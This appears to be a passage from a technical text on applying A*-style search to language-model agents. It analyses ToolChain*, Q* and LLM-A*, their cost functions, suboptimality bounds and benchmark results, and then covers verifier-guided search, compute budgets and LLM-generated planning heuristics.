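A planner must also be able to drop one branch and return to another. This is easy while the plan is only text, but Li's survey lists tool use among the tasks whose actions may not be reversible. For example, an agent may not be able to cancel a ticket it has bought. If the agent avoids this problem by planning everything before it acts, it has to guess what its tool calls will return.

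### How ToolChain* computes its costs

*ToolChain\** (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies A\* to this kind of tree. Its planner selects the unexpanded state with the smallest g + h. It prompts the language model with the function documentation, a few solved examples, the task and the calls so far, and samples ten suggestions for the next call. It then removes duplicates, adds the remaining calls to the tree and scores them.

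Each score combines a memory of successful plans with a signal from the language model. All four ingredients lie between 0 and 1.

| Ingredient | Used in | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Match, m | g | how much of the plan so far appears, in the same order, in the most similar stored plan |
| Agreement, a | g | the share of the ten samples that suggested this call |
| Position, p | h | how late the call comes in stored plans, on average |
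| Progress, r | h | steps taken so far, divided by the length of a complete plan that the model imagines |

With the default weights, the formulas are

step cost = √((1 − m) · (1 − a))

h = √((1 − p) · (1 − r)).

The planner adds up the step costs along the path to get g, but it computes h only once, for the latest call. (A later survey, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, prints a sum in h as well, which the original does not have.)

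Suppose the agent has set the location and chosen to buy. In eight of the ten samples, the next action is to set the home type, and in the other two it is to set the price.

| Next call | m | a | Step cost | p | r | h | Step cost + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home type | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Maximum price | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

The planner expands the home type first. The other call stays in OPEN, and the planner returns to it if costs rise along the first branch. The agent can therefore abandon a mistake that an agent following a single sequence of calls might continue from.

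### What ToolChain* achieved

Zhuang and colleagues tested the planner on 390 tasks in four environments: searching for homes, booking trips, editing spreadsheets and directing a simulated household. The table gives success rates averaged over the four. AdaPlanner revises a single plan in response to feedback. Tree-of-Thoughts uses the language model to evaluate partial solutions and keeps the best. Monte Carlo tree search simulates complete continuations to estimate how good a step is.

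| Method | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 59.2% | 70.0% |
| AdaPlanner | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Tree-of-Thoughts, breadth-first | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| ToolChain\* | 68.5% | 74.7% |

With GPT-4, ToolChain\*'s lead over the next best method is about ten tasks out of 390, so a different set of random samples might change it noticeably. The difference in speed was larger. With GPT-3.5, Zhuang and colleagues report that ToolChain\* ran 37% faster than breadth-first Tree-of-Thoughts and 416% faster than Monte Carlo tree search, which needs many model calls to play out each continuation. ToolChain\* was still slower than writing out one plan without searching.

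Removing h from the cost function lowered the average success rate with GPT-3.5 from 68.5% to 62.3%. Removing g lowered it to 40.3%, because the planner then favoured the shortest plans whether or not they completed the task.

These figures measure how often the agent succeeded, but not how close its plans came to the lowest cost. Zhuang and colleagues refer to finding "globally optimal" solutions, but they give no proof and do not discuss whether h is admissible.

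### Which conditions ToolChain* meets

A suboptimality factor requires additive, non-negative edge costs, a lower bound on the remaining cost, a complete list of actions and a correct goal test. ToolChain\* meets the first condition, since g is a sum of numbers between 0 and 1. But these numbers measure how unusual or doubtful a call looks, which may be only weakly related to its true cost. If the model gives the same wrong call in all ten samples, that call's step cost is zero. A search for the lowest total therefore favors mistakes the model makes confidently, just as it favors any plan whose cost a model underestimates.

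The heuristic h can overestimate the remaining cost. For example, if one step remains and all ten samples agree on it, the remaining cost is zero, but h can still be positive. Because h never exceeds 1, it overestimates by at most 1, and the earlier result for heuristics with a fixed maximum error applies. If the planner returns the first finished plan it selects, that plan costs at most 1 more than the cheapest finished plan in the tree. If the cheapest plan has six steps costing 0.3 each, for a total of 1.8, the returned plan costs at most 2.8.

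This limit covers only the calls that the model sampled. If each sample has a 5% chance of being the right call, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples is. The planner then can't find any plan that uses the call at that point. A finished plan can also be incorrect. In mathematical reasoning, for example, a chain of steps can have the lowest cost in the tree and still end in a wrong answer.

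### Q*: a learned value for each reasoning step

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, search over lines of mathematical working or short pieces of code. Their method maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost, and its priority is

f = g + λ · h.

Here the heuristic h is a learned estimate of the best chance of reaching a correct answer from the current state. For training, the language model completes partial solutions many times, and each step's label is the best result among its completions. At each expansion, the planner considers only the model's six most likely next steps. It collects six complete answers and returns the one with the highest f.

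For the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, the accumulated reward g is the lowest score that a separate model gave to any step, not the sum of the step rewards. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, g is 0.6, and a fourth step scoring 0.7 leaves it unchanged. For the harder MATH benchmark, Wang and colleagues set g to zero because the scoring model's training data included test problems. The planner then ranks states only by h, which makes it a greedy search.

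When a planner maximises reward, an admissible h must never be too low. A learned average can be too low, and so can its training labels. If a correct continuation has a 2% chance of appearing, 50 attempts will all miss it 36% of the time, and the step is then labelled zero even though it can lead to a correct answer.

Q\*'s goal test accepts any complete answer, because the correct one is unknown during the search. The paper mentions that A\* is optimal with an admissible heuristic, but does not show that its learned values are admissible. Wei and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that Q\* may generalise poorly and is not guaranteed to save computation as expected.

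### LLM-A*: exact costs and suggested waypoints

LLM-A\* leaves much less to the model. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-A\**, plan routes on maps with known obstacles. The language model only suggests a list of waypoints, and the program deletes any that lie inside an obstacle. The planner computes distances, checks for collisions and recognises the goal exactly. Its priority for a state n is

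f(n) = g(n) + h(n) + d(t, n),

where d(t, n) is the distance from n to the current waypoint t. When the search reaches t, it moves on to the next waypoint and recomputes every priority in OPEN.

The sum h + d can exceed the remaining cost, so the search is no longer optimal. The paper presents the method without a suboptimality factor, but if both distances are straight lines, a factor of 2 follows from the earlier argument for weighted A\* without re-expansions. Suppose the planner selects n while m, an earlier state on the cheapest path to n, is still in OPEN. Let k be the cost of the path from m to n. Then

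g(n) ≤ g(m) + [h(m) − h(n)] + [d(t, m) − d(t, n)] ≤ g(m) + 2k,

because neither straight-line distance can fall by more than k along that path. This is the same inequality that weighted A\* satisfies with w = 2, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The returned path therefore costs at most twice the minimum, however bad the waypoints are. Multiplying d by 0.5 would reduce the factor to 1.5.

The experiment used 100 maps with ten pairs of start and goal positions on each. The table compares LLM-A\*, using GPT-3.5, with ordinary A\* and with dynamic weighted A\*, which lowers the weight as the search gets deeper. All figures are percentages of the A\* value.

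| Method | Search operations | Storage | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dynamic weighted A\*, w = 2 | 60.9 | 78.5 | 100.2 |
| LLM-A\*, prompted with examples | 57.4 | 75.0 | 102.4 |
| LLM-A\*, prompted to reason step by step | 69.5 | 83.7 | 102.5 |

The waypoints saved slightly more search operations than the weight did with one prompting method, and fewer with the other. The paths were longer with both methods. The comparison counts only search operations, so it leaves out the time the language model takes to answer. A focal search could use the waypoints to order FOCAL and still keep the path cost within any factor of optimal the user chose.

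The exact parts of the planner were essential for producing valid paths reliably. When the language models wrote whole paths themselves, only 8% to 16% were valid, compared with all of the paths from LLM-A\*.

The next table compares the three methods.

| Condition | ToolChain\* | Q\* | LLM-A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, non-negative costs | yes, but from model scores | no | yes, exact distances |
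| Lower bound on remaining cost | no, up to 1 too high | no | no, but a factor of 2 holds with straight-line distances |
| Complete list of actions | no, ten samples | no, six steps | yes, for the chosen grid |
| Correct goal test | no | no | yes |

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a different method with almost the same name, *LLM A\**, in which a language model proposes a robot's moves and a person accepts or rejects them. They call the resulting paths "near-optimal" based on comparisons with A\* on a few small maps, but they don't prove a bound.

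### What followed

All these systems used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Later work turned mostly to Monte Carlo tree search, which takes up the longest part of the 2025 survey, while A\* gets only a few pages. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses ToolChain\* and Q\* as its examples of A\* with composite costs.

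Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a heuristic in advance. It follows promising steps to the edge of the tree, adds a new step, completes the solution from there and passes the result back up. At each state s, it picks the step with the largest value of

average result + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried step a, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a state 100 times. A step with an average of 0.7 after 80 tries scores 0.94, and one with an average of 0.5 after 5 tries scores 1.46, so the search tries the second.

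These averages can guide a search well, but they are not lower bounds on cost, so they can't certify a suboptimality factor. Researchers also train models on the solutions these searches find, so that the models can later produce similar reasoning without an external search.

The 2026 survey recommends tree search mainly for tasks where a program can check the final result, such as coding with unit tests or mathematics with numerical answers. On these tasks, it reports typical gains of 10% to 40% over using the model's single most likely answer. On open-ended tasks that no program can check, the gains are usually marginal.

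### Limiting the money and limiting the loss

An agent's spending on search is much easier to bound than the quality of its result. The agent knows the length of each prompt and can cap the length of the reply, so it can compute the maximum price of a model call before making it. If an expansion costs at most 2 cents and the budget is $1, the agent can make 50 expansions without exceeding the budget, and this limit doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

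The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues proposes reporting the computation for each problem as roughly

2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify,

where P is a model's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the cost of any external checks. The policy is the model that suggests steps, and the evaluator scores them. Suppose a policy with 70 billion parameters processes 20,000 tokens and an evaluator with 7 billion processes 100,000. The evaluator then accounts for a third of the computation, even though it is ten times smaller.

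Software can also enforce some limits on the plan itself. In one trip-booking task for ToolChain\*, the agent must book train tickets from Des Moines to Cape Coral for no more than $280 each, and it can pass this limit to the booking function. If the function works correctly, no ticket will exceed $280, but the agent may still book the wrong date. A model may score that plan 0.9. Unless the score's error is bounded, neither the score nor the price limit bounds the loss from a useless ticket.

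### When more search does harm

If a model also judges the results, a larger search gives its mistakes more chances to matter. Suppose that 10% of a language model's answers are correct and 0.1% are wrong in a way that a learned verifier scores above every correct answer. The verifier ranks all other wrong answers below the correct ones. Best-of-N selection then succeeds if the N samples include at least one correct answer and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

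0.999^N − 0.899^N.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

The verifier ranks almost every answer correctly, and a small search benefits greatly from it, but a large search nearly always finds one of the verifier's rare mistakes. A quantilizer reduces this effect by limiting how far the agent can move from the model's ordinary answers.

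*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang, 2025) found a related problem in experiments comparing verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. The experiments tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. They used two kinds of verifier, one that predicts the final outcome of a partial solution and one that scores individual steps.

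With few samples, verifier-guided search did better than repeated sampling because it used them on promising partial solutions. As the number of samples grew, its advantage shrank, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. The study attributes this to verifiers that ranked valid partial solutions too low, so that the search discarded every path to a correct answer. The problem was worse on difficult questions and on questions unlike the training data.

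Suppose a verifier makes this mistake on 20% of problems, and always on the same ones. Guided search can then solve at most 80% of problems, however many samples it draws. Repeated sampling has no such limit on finding a correct answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts include at least one correct answer 87% of the time. The agent still needs a reliable way to recognise that answer, so repeated sampling helps most where an exact check exists.

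The accuracy a verifier needs depends on the task. In an earlier study, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Ziru Chen and colleagues used database queries and mathematical problems to test how the accuracy of the component that judges candidates affects the results. Tree search needed a judge at least 90% accurate to do significantly better than generating several complete answers and picking the best-rated one. With language models as judges, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower and brought almost no improvement.

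The 2026 survey likewise warns that search can exploit the errors of a weak reward model, so that more attempts lower accuracy. It recommends simple re-ranking in such cases, and suggests replacing some of the learned scores with formal rules that forbid certain sequences of actions, because a program can check such rules exactly.

### Language models that write heuristics

A language model can also write a planner's heuristic function instead of judging plans itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp asked a language model to write several heuristic functions in Python for each planning domain, such as moving blocks or delivering packages. They tested these functions on training problems with greedy best-first search and kept the best one for new problems. The language model is therefore needed only once per domain,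 and the planner runs ordinary code at every state.

The chosen heuristics solved many more of the new problems than the leading general-purpose heuristics, and were competitive with the strongest method that learns a heuristic for each domain. They did this even though their planner was written in unoptimised Python, while the competing planners used highly optimised C++.

In this system, the formal description of the domain supplies the actions, their costs and the goal. Any plan the planner returns is valid for the problem as described, because the planner applies every action according to the exact rules. A bad heuristic can still slow the search. The planner may also fail to find a plan if the heuristic's code crashes, or if the heuristic marks a solvable state as a dead end and the planner discards it.

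Greedy best-first search does not guarantee a suboptimality factor, and the generated code is not guaranteed to be admissible. A focal search would guarantee a suboptimality factor if it computed f_min from a separate admissible heuristic and used the generated code only to order FOCAL.

The focal search would probably solve fewer problems in the same time, partly because it would evaluate two heuristics at each state. A user who needs a plan quickly could run the greedy search, then certify its plan using the f_min from a separate A\* search with the admissible heuristic.
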